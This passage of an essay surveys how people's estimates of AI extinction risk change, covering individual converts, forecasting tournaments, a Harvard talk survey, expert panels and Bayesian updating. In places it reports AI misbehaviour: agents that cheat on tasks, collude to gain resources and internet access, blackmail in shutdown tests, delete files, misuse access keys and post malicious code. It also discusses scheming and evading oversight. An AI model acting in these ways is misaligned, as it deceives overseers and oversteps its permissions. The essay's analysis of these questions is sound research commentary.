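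Evan Hubinger agreed that this kind of counting fails, but said his own arguments had always counted something else, such as the possible settings of a network's weights. That would be better evidence, because training more easily finds a solution that many settings produce. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to do the count. His reply is convincing, but it only removes an argument for scheming and, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove scheming impossible.

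Pope added to the positive case in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, from 2023. Yudkowsky often compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that want things like ice cream. Pope thinks the comparison is misleading. Evolution could shape people's values only indirectly, through the brain's reward circuits, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. Training adjusts the network's own thinking, and by the time it shapes a language model's values, the model has a concept of human values. Pope also argues that few methods of learning produce powerful minds at all, and that language models should turn out more like people than Yudkowsky expects because they learn mostly from human writing.

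That last step is weaker than the rest, because people lie, seek power and resist death, and they write about all three. Bengio starts from the same fact, that models imitate humans, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Pope advises avoiding the ice cream problem by not rewarding AIs for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, and it is harder when the actions are too complicated for a grader to judge. Borretti became alarmed for roughly this reason.

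Turner's conclusion was also narrower than his title, because it excluded systems that companies deliberately train to act on their own. When a commenter asked about training a model for an extremely long time to achieve results, he conceded that this could be "a very bad idea". Companies have since moved a long way toward that kind of training. He also still worried about other existential risks, including misuse by governments and the concentration of power. Turner had held much of the older theory and became more optimistic, but he gave no p(doom), and it isn't clear that he left the pessimist camp. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%, and there is no sign that he or Belrose ever put it much higher, so neither counts as a convert.

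People can also give up the theory but stay worried. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, a safety researcher describes starting in 2018 with the worldview of Yudkowsky's institute and expecting future AI to search explicitly for the best plan, as the Go program AlphaGo does. The researcher later came to expect a slower takeoff, which is reassuring, but also shorter timelines.

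The blogger who had feared superintelligence since about 2016 moved furthest from expecting doom, reporting in 2025 that a once serious fear of extinction had almost disappeared. The blogger argued, first, that a language model will never want anything because it has nothing at stake, unlike a living thing, which must keep its temperature and blood sugar within limits or die. Second, current AI can't invent new explanations, so it won't lead to human-level intelligence. Third, an AI that could invent them would be able to work out what is right as well as what is true, and so would become morally better than people.

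This was a conversion, but the reasons for it look weaker now. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Humans are an obvious counterexample to the moral argument, since they can explain why cruelty is wrong and still run factory farms, as the blogger concedes. And an agent evidently doesn't need a body to protect in order to seek resources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

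Nobody gave those agents a utility function, so the pessimists' expectation about behavior has held up better than the theory behind it. Optimists can fairly answer that the agents were still trying to score well on tasks people had set them, which is very different from pursuing an alien goal regardless of the consequences. But an agent that takes resources to pass a test can do harm whether or not a utility function describes its behavior.

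### Reassurance from well-behaved models

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made the largest documented cut in a p(doom). In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of AI extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and thought that people could use trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones. His new estimate is still too high to place him clearly among the optimists. He also made it before that summer's incidents, so it may not be his view today.

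Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at two AI safety organizations, had a similar change of mind and quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. He had explained his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default*. In his experience, models are nice and somewhat naive, and more training makes them better at doing what their developers want.

Garriga-Alonso reinterprets some of the best-known evidence against them. In one experiment, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers bought shares on an insider tip. He thinks the agent had guessed what the managers wanted. The rate of misbehavior fell to almost 0% when the instructions clearly forbade such trades and rose to almost 100% when they clearly encouraged them. In another experiment, researchers built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, and rewarded the model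 for passing it. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the detector.

He also argues that developers can read models' written reasoning, that this reasoning has never contained a plan to take over the world, and that current models aren't capable enough to hide one. Because progress has been smooth and new models are expensive to build, he thinks no single model will suddenly be able to defeat everyone else. Developers can therefore fail many times, learn from each failure, and use every trustworthy model to help train the next.

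Commenters on the post criticized its description of today's models. One said models lied to him every day by inventing quotations and pretending to have finished work. Another cited Anthropic's figures, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of a set of impossible programming tasks even after being told to report the problem instead. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a broad tendency to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of other aims, and adds that on hard tasks AIs sometimes delete files or use access keys they shouldn't. People disagree partly because they look at different tasks, since a model that is honest in conversation may still cut corners when it works alone on a long job it can't complete.

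A harder objection, raised by one commenter, is that an AI might start to seek power only once it is capable enough to see power's use. The commenter compared this to a weak chess program, which doesn't steer toward good endgames because it can't yet tell which endgames are good. If this is right, we can infer little about later models from the absence of takeover plans in today's. Garriga-Alonso answers that the warning signs should appear gradually, but this is plausible only as long as people can still read and understand what the systems are doing.

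He seems less sure of this now. In a later edit to a footnote about insider trading, he calls his remark there naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post". In the original post, he had stopped expecting a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which comes close to a defection for a safety researcher. But he still worried about other catastrophes, and listed bioterrorism and permanent rule by one person among the problems he wanted to work on next.

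Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, drew a more limited conclusion from much of the same evidence. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo, because the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied and cheated a lot. Anthropic then began to measure alignment with automated audits, in which one AI puts the model into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges its behavior. Between May and November 2025, each new Claude model did better than the last, and the rate of blackmail and similar behavior in Anthropic's tests fell to essentially zero. Leike writes that he has never been more optimistic about alignment.

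But he also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since they can understand what current models do. He wants people to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest, since he does not expect them to align superintelligence directly. A commenter pointed out that science catches mistakes because different researchers make different ones. If five reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only one error in 100,000 gets past all of them when they are independent, but one in ten does when they are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

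Hubinger, Leike's colleague, rates current models even more highly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over an average person's. He is still very worried about future systems. Neither man has left the pessimist camp, and Leike had been fairly optimistic about alignment since 2022.

Better behavior doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because the stakes are rising too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, from March 2026, makes this point: models are becoming more aligned, but not fast enough for what they can now do. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a new model fails a tenth as often per task as the old one. If people give it five times as many tasks, and each failure does four times as much damage, the expected harm is

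1/10 × 5 × 4 = 2

times what it was. Stuart Russell thinks that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do it without regulation, Transformer reports. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the existential risk from misalignment at 7% if governments cooperate and invest heavily in safety. That is close to Dalrymple's figure, but Dalrymple's assumes no further progress.

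The summer's incidents supported the more cautious view. A Claude agent posted malicious code during a British government test only months after Leike reported near-perfect results on blackmail tests. Good scores on known tests evidently don't rule out bad behavior in new situations. The incidents also fit Garriga-Alonso's claim that people can fail and survive, though that is reassuring only if they keep noticing the failures.

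### Smaller shifts in mood

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum lowered their estimate of the chance of doom from about 5% to 1%, apparently in the second half of 2025, for mostly political reasons. AGI seemed to be getting further away, which left more time for regulation. Revenue was spreading among many companies, so no single one seemed likely to dominate. The public was coming to dislike AI and would support attempts to restrain it. The writer also noted that many past predictions of the end of the world had been wrong. As reasons for concern, the writer listed tension between the United States and China and the possibility that humanity gets only one chance.

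The writer called the numbers a matter of mood and spent about half an hour on the post. A commenter reasonably asked why these considerations added up to a fivefold fall. Forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo moved their timelines earlier again in 2026, which reversed one of the reasons, but public hostility to AI remains an obstacle to the companies. Since 5% was already at the border between the camps, the writer was updating an estimate more than changing sides. The writer also preferred studying the problem to pushing for a slowdown in the next two years, which is a judgement about policy as well as danger.

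An author at Simon Fraser University started out much more frightened. In *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, the author recalls taking the microphone after a talk and telling a room full of undergraduates that humanity was engaged in "the worst thing humans have ever done". While finishing a book on the subject, the author came to feel that doom was inevitable, although the book put the chance of extinction by 2070 at 12.8%. The author became somewhat more hopeful after reading sceptics, Redwood Research's work and Dalrymple's announcement of his new estimate. Because Dalrymple's change helped cause this one, the two are not independent evidence that the danger has fallen.

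The podcaster Nathan Labenz is also a little more optimistic that people can build reliably good AI, but he gives a p(doom) of 10% to 90% in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*. He and the Canadian author remain pessimists.

### Shapiro's break with the movement

David Shapiro defected from the AI safety movement, which he had joined a couple of years before ChatGPT and which led him to start his YouTube channel. His book assumed that superintelligence was coming soon, that nobody could control it, and that people should therefore give it values that would make it more benevolent over time. He explains why he left in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2025).

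One reason was that he found it easy, in his own experiments, to give AI models whatever values he wanted. This is evidence against the claim that alignment is impossible, at least for the models he tried. But the same methods could also instill bad values, and Leike notes that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

Another reason was that, according to Shapiro, members of the movement "ganged up on and bullied" him when he argued that a pause was politically impossible. He also writes that predicting doom had made him famous, that he found the fame intoxicating, and that it gives prominent pessimists a motive to continue. All of this may be true, and it is a good reason to leave a movement, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A former pessimist can also win an audience by attacking his old allies.

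His best argument was that the predictions of catastrophe lacked real-world evidence. When he asked for data, he got thought experiments and a few papers in which researchers had set up artificial situations to make models misbehave. In 2025 it was fair to ask for real-world examples, though a cautious person might not have waited for them. A year later, OpenAI's agents hacked a real company without being told to. That is far from a catastrophe, but it is the kind of evidence he said was missing.

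## How often people change their minds, as measured

No known study counts conversions directly. To do that, researchers would have to ask a large group of people for their p(doom), ask the same people again a year or more later, and publish how many had switched camps. Individual cases such as Fernando Borretti's and David Shapiro's can't show how common conversions are, because both men stand out in this dispute for having changed their minds, and people whose views stay the same rarely publish essays saying so.

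Researchers have come close to measuring how often people change sides on AI risk by having opponents argue for weeks, polling an audience before and after a talk, and asking experts and the public the same questions months or years apart. The most useful of these studies lists each participant's p(doom) before and after, but it included only 22 people.

### Four months of argument in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and asked them to estimate the chance of various disasters by 2100. Participants explained and discussed their estimates with one another. They could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other people's answers.

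Experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI more than about any other danger. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

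The tournament's format was probably part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, one participant reported learning a lot from live conversations but doubted that a comment thread had ever had the same effect. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by then. A third commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually committed. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so participants had plenty of arguments to consider but little new evidence.

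Karger and colleagues suspect that people also sought support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later showed that the superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and by more than the experts had. On three tests of language models, the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models went on to achieve, while the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. Those errors came to light only after the tournament, so they couldn't have changed anyone's mind during it.

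Estimates of p(doom) can also depend on the answer format. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to another commenter. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants much less, since experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it, so small changes in very low estimates deserve little weight.

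### Eight weeks with 22 people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and better conditions for debate. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned people, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the concerned participants came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the project and also funds AI safety research.

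Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, tried to summarize that person's view, and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. They also debated on a forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Risk Analysis* published the study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

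Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
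| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |
| Kept the same estimate | 1 | 5 |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |

The eleventh sceptic changed a figure only to correct a typo.

Nobody changed sides. The most worried sceptic finished at 2%, below the least worried member of the concerned group, who finished at 2.4%. The participant at 2.4% had started at only 4%, near the border between the groups, and moved too little to count as a convert. The largest rise among the sceptics, in percentage points, was from 0.4% to 1.1%. The largest fall in the concerned group was from 60% to 30%, which left that person still clearly a pessimist.

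Zero out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that one person in eight converted in any eight-week period. A group of 22 would still contain no converts

(1 − 1/8)^22 ≈ 5%

of the time, so the study can rule out a rate much higher than that but not a lower one. If the true rate were 2% every eight weeks, a group this size would show no converts about 64% of the time, yet some 12% of people would convert within a year. The researchers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly. People nearer the border are probably easier to convert, and the study had hardly any of them.

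### Why the concerned group's estimate fell

Most of the fall from 25% to 20% seems to have been caused by society's response to AI risk rather than by the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were beginning to take the risk seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave this as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, thinking it had made a slowdown more likely, and cited a public statement by leading figures in the field. Another went from 25% to 20% because the reaction had exceeded already high expectations. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in the original estimate.

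The six people's estimates fell by a combined 55 percentage points, and these three people account for 38 of those points. The debate may have prompted some of their thinking, especially about regulation, but they attributed their changes to events outside it.

The other three offer little more evidence of persuasion. One gave no reason. Another found that modern humans' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected, and so saw it as a less alarming guide to what a smarter species would do to us. The third lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after the discussions made it seem more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone. That outcome falls outside the study's question, but most pessimists would still call it a catastrophe, so this person may have been no less worried.

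The sceptics heard more from the other side. The researchers gave them a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history, and held three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Nine of the eleven sceptics revised their figures, but in both directions, and the median hardly moved. If the sceptics had doubted the risk mainly because they didn't know the arguments, as Field suspects many researchers do, they should have become noticeably more worried.

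Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, each group stated the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and three of the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics, but most people on both sides were satisfied with their opponents.

Nor did the groups disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Taking these as estimates of P(A) and dividing them into the final p(doom) figures gives a rough value for P(C | A), the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives:

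sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

Almost the whole disagreement is therefore about what happens once powerful AI exists. News that AI is improving quickly alarmed Yoshua Bengio, but these sceptics had much less to learn from it because they already expected very capable machines this century. They did expect the consequences to take longer. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

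The groups agreed more closely about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable in that time. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk this century was far too high. Their low p(doom) for 2100 puts the sceptics with the optimists, but some of them would support a good deal of caution.

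### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidates, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

To measure a crux, the researchers asked each person for three numbers: their p(doom), the chance that the answer would be yes, and what their p(doom) would become if it was. Writing Q for a yes, these have to satisfy

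p(doom) = P(Q) × p(doom | Q) + P(not Q) × p(doom | not Q),

which makes it possible to work out the effect of a no. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person with a p(doom) of 25% who sees a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her p(doom) to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, comes back to 25%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

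The researchers scored each crux by how much better someone would expect to predict a catastrophe after learning the answer. A question can score badly even if a yes would greatly change the person's forecast, because a yes is unlikely and they would learn almost nothing from a no. Learning the answer to the crux in the example is 5% to 10% as valuable as hearing from an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the people in each group had a crux that valuable.

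It was much harder to find a question whose answer would bring the two groups together. The best question was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

A yes would raise the median p(doom) in the concerned group from 22.9% to 30.5%, and in the sceptical group from 0.1% to 0.25%. Both sides would be more worried, but they would be further apart in percentage points. A no would bring them closer, though not by much. Someone with the concerned group's median figures would fall to

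(22.9% − 0.25 × 30.5%) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 20.4%,

and a sceptic who had expected a no all along would barely move. After weighing both answers, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the crux would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That is where the figure of 5% comes from.

A few people would change their estimates much more than the medians suggest. Two sceptics said a yes would raise their p(doom) to 5%, one from 0.5% and the other from 0.02%. One concerned participant said it would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to have these abilities would hide them, so one that demonstrated them to its testers would probably be safe. The same finding could therefore move people in each group toward the other's view, and one of the most worried participants could even change sides.

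The cruxes may also have been weak because 2030 is early in a forecast that runs to 2100, or because the participants missed better questions. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about economic growth and progress on alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies, AI that seeks power and, above all, whether other superforecasters changed their minds.

For the median sceptic, whether AI would solve new mathematical problems or could write long programs without bugs had no value as a crux. Going by these 2023 answers, AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 should not change a typical sceptic's p(doom), though people can be wrong about what will change their minds. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory. OpenAI's agents have since provided something like that, but the study ended too early to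 show whether it persuaded them.

### One evening at Harvard

A talk changed more minds in about an hour than the eight-week project did, but its audience was already worried. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued to about 180 people at Harvard that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

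*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 matched respondents, meaning people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The speaker co-authored this study of his own persuasiveness, so he has an interest in the result, although the paper sets out its limitations in some detail.

Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. After the event, 33% chose a higher range, 61% chose the same one and 7% chose a lower one. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

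| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.

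People who had heard less beforehand shifted more, as one would expect if most of the effect came from hearing arguments for the first time. This may help explain why the 2023 debate, between people who knew the subject or had studied it for weeks, changed so few minds. The fall among experts is too small to interpret, since only two of the ten changed their answer.

Random variation can't explain the overall rise. Careless answers should move estimates up about as often as down, but 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them. Still, there was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares also report no later survey, so we don't know whether the new estimates lasted.

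Few of these changes can have been conversions. Before the event, 57% of the respondents already put the risk at 40% or more, far above any plausible dividing line between optimists and pessimists. The median answer to a very similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. For the Harvard question, respondents also had to assume that nobody would do much to restrain the AI companies, which would raise most people's estimates. The closest figure to a count of converts would be the number who moved out of the lowest range, "under 5%", but the paper doesn't give it.

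### The same experts, asked again

Panel studies, which return to the same people later, can detect slow changes. Researchers began the earliest one on AI forecasts in 2016 by asking people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted all 352 respondents again in 2019 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. These 49 had first given machines an even chance of reaching that level by 2062, and in 2019 they moved the date to 2076.

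With so few people, the 14-year delay could easily be chance. It is interesting mainly because comparing separate groups of researchers would suggest almost no change. The full 2016 sample had given 2058, and 289 other researchers in 2019 gave 2060, although the later survey defined the milestone a little differently. Some shorter-term forecasts moved much earlier. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034.

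These are changes in timelines, not in p(doom). Zhang and colleagues also asked how good or bad the arrival of such machines would be. The median researcher gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and the overall answers resembled those from 2016. But that comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show how many individuals changed their view of the danger.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is larger and more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in the summer of 2025 with their forecasts about nine months later. They predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In the second survey,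 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The 74% figure overstates how settled people were. A full point separates the credit card level from the electricity level, so someone could change their mind quite a lot and still count as stable. Among the matched experts, the share who thought the electricity level most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

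Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, after nine months of ordinary news. This suggests that events can bring the two groups together faster than argument does, at least on how important AI will be. It is less clear that events would do the same for views on AI's danger. An AI that cured most diseases and one that killed everybody could both reach level 10, so an optimist and a pessimist can give the same forecast and still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

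Published AGI timelines are a third measure of how individuals change their minds. A chart from April 2026 tracks people who had made at least two dated forecasts. Most of them moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, almost everyone who revised a forecast moved it later, including Dario Amodei, Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier again.

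The chart is a rough guide, because people defined AGI differently and the chart's maker rounded dates and estimated some of the margins of error. It also covers only people who choose to publish forecasts. But it shows how much the results depend on when people are surveyed. Someone who lengthened their timeline by two years in 2025 and shortened it by two years in 2026 would appear not to have changed their mind if surveyed only before the first change and after the second.

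### Net change and gross change

People who switch in opposite directions can also cancel one another out in the totals. Net change is the number of people who joined a camp minus the number who left it, while gross change is the sum of the two. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Pessimists in the first year | Became pessimists | Stopped being pessimists | Pessimists in the second year | Net change | Gross change |
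|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 400 | 10 | 10 | 400 | 0 | 20 |
| Group Y | 400 | 150 | 150 | 400 | 0 | 300 |

A pollster who questioned a new sample each year would find 40% pessimists both times in both groups, even though 2% of people changed sides in group X and 30% did in group Y. The pollster might conclude that nobody changes sides, and would have to ask the same people twice to tell the groups apart.

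In the expert panel, a real but milder example, 15% rose and 11% fell, so the net movement was 4 percentage points and the gross movement was 26%. Gross movement measures how often people change their minds, but most published figures on opinion about AI, especially those for the public, show only net movement.

### Public opinion

The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Its latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

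| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared and Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio warned about AI risk. Overall concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but over those three years it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

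Some of this comes from changes in who belongs to each age group, rather than from people changing their minds. Someone who was 28 in 2023 had left the youngest group by 2026, and about a quarter of that group turns over in three years. The margins of error are also wider for each age group than for the whole sample. Even so, differences this large are hard to explain unless some people's views moved in opposite directions, and more changes could have cancelled out within each age group.

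Pew's question also measures something very different from p(doom). A person may be concerned about AI because of jobs, privacy or schoolwork without having thought about extinction. Jobs are a large part of the concern. McClain and Park report that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

Another American survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did return to the same people, and 1,241 adults answered in both February–March and June–July 2026. Among them, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years fell by 1.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

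Individual answers were much less steady. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. If the answers were equally spread out both times, with the same average, the typical difference between a person's two answers was

√(1 − 0.64) = 0.6

times what it would have been if the two answers had been unrelated. So there was a lot of movement in four months, almost all of which cancelled out.

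Some of that movement was surely noise, since a person with no firm opinion may answer "somewhat negative" in March and "equally positive and negative" in July without having reconsidered anything. Such noise cancels out in the net figure but inflates the gross one, so counting everyone who gave a different answer would exaggerate how many people had changed their minds. The expert panel has the same problem, though people who forecast regularly are probably more consistent.

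The Annenberg survey could detect a real shift in opinion. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose by 12.5 points among the same respondents, far more than chance would explain. For the steadier answers, researchers would need to interview people at least three times to separate real change from noise. Careless answers should differ about as much after a month as after two years, while real changes of mind should accumulate.

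## How much change the evidence alone should produce

Nobody changed sides in the eight-week study, and conversions seem rare elsewhere too. That is a sign of stubbornness only if reasonable people with the same evidence would have changed their minds more often. Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much change to expect from them.

### Updating in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how belief should respond to evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A p(doom) of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. After seeing some evidence, a person should hold

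new odds = old odds × P(evidence | doom) / P(evidence | no doom).

The fraction at the end measures the strength of the evidence. If an event is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, everyone who accepts that figure should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten, whatever those odds were before.

The median sceptic finished the study at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. To get from the lower figure to the higher one, a sceptic would need evidence that multiplies the odds by

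(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (0.0012 ÷ 0.9988) ≈ 208.

If each piece of evidence doubled the odds, changing sides would take about eight independent pieces. Eight newspaper reports of the same incident count as one piece.

| Evidence multiplies the odds by | A sceptic at 0.12% moves to | A concerned person at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 100 | 11% | 96% |
| 208 | 20% | 98% |

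Evidence worth a factor of ten is strong, and both people in the second row respond to it fully. Yet neither changes camp, and the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70. Someone who looked only at the percentages might think the sceptic had ignored the evidence.

The same is true of the study's best crux. If the answer turned out to be yes, the concerned group would move further in percentage points, but the median sceptic's odds would rise by a factor of 2.5, compared with only 1.5 for the median concerned participant.

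The distance between the groups also depends on the question. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 47, compared with 208 for existential catastrophe. Some of the disagreement about existential catastrophe is therefore about whether humanity would recover from a disaster, not whether one would happen.

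### Changes of mind that people can see coming

A coherent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If she expected to be more worried next year on average, she would have a reason to be more worried now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people often break this rule when reasoning about AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes many people becoming much more worried when a better model comes out. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to improve this much, they should have been worried already.

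He also notes that a person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will move, though the rule is often misread to mean that she never can. Suppose she is about to open the newspaper and is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. She can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise by one percentage point. But there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

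Carlsmith's main example is GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Imagine someone who gives it an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If it is, she would put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her p(doom) should already be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But the model is far away and doesn't feel real, so she guesses that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise her p(doom) only to 20%, which puts her at 18% today. When the model arrives and is as clever as she predicted, she is frightened and jumps to 50%. Nothing she has learned about the model explains the 30 points above her 20% guess.

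He made a similar mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these numbers imply that if he saw such machines, he would still be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. He realised soon afterwards that he would be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

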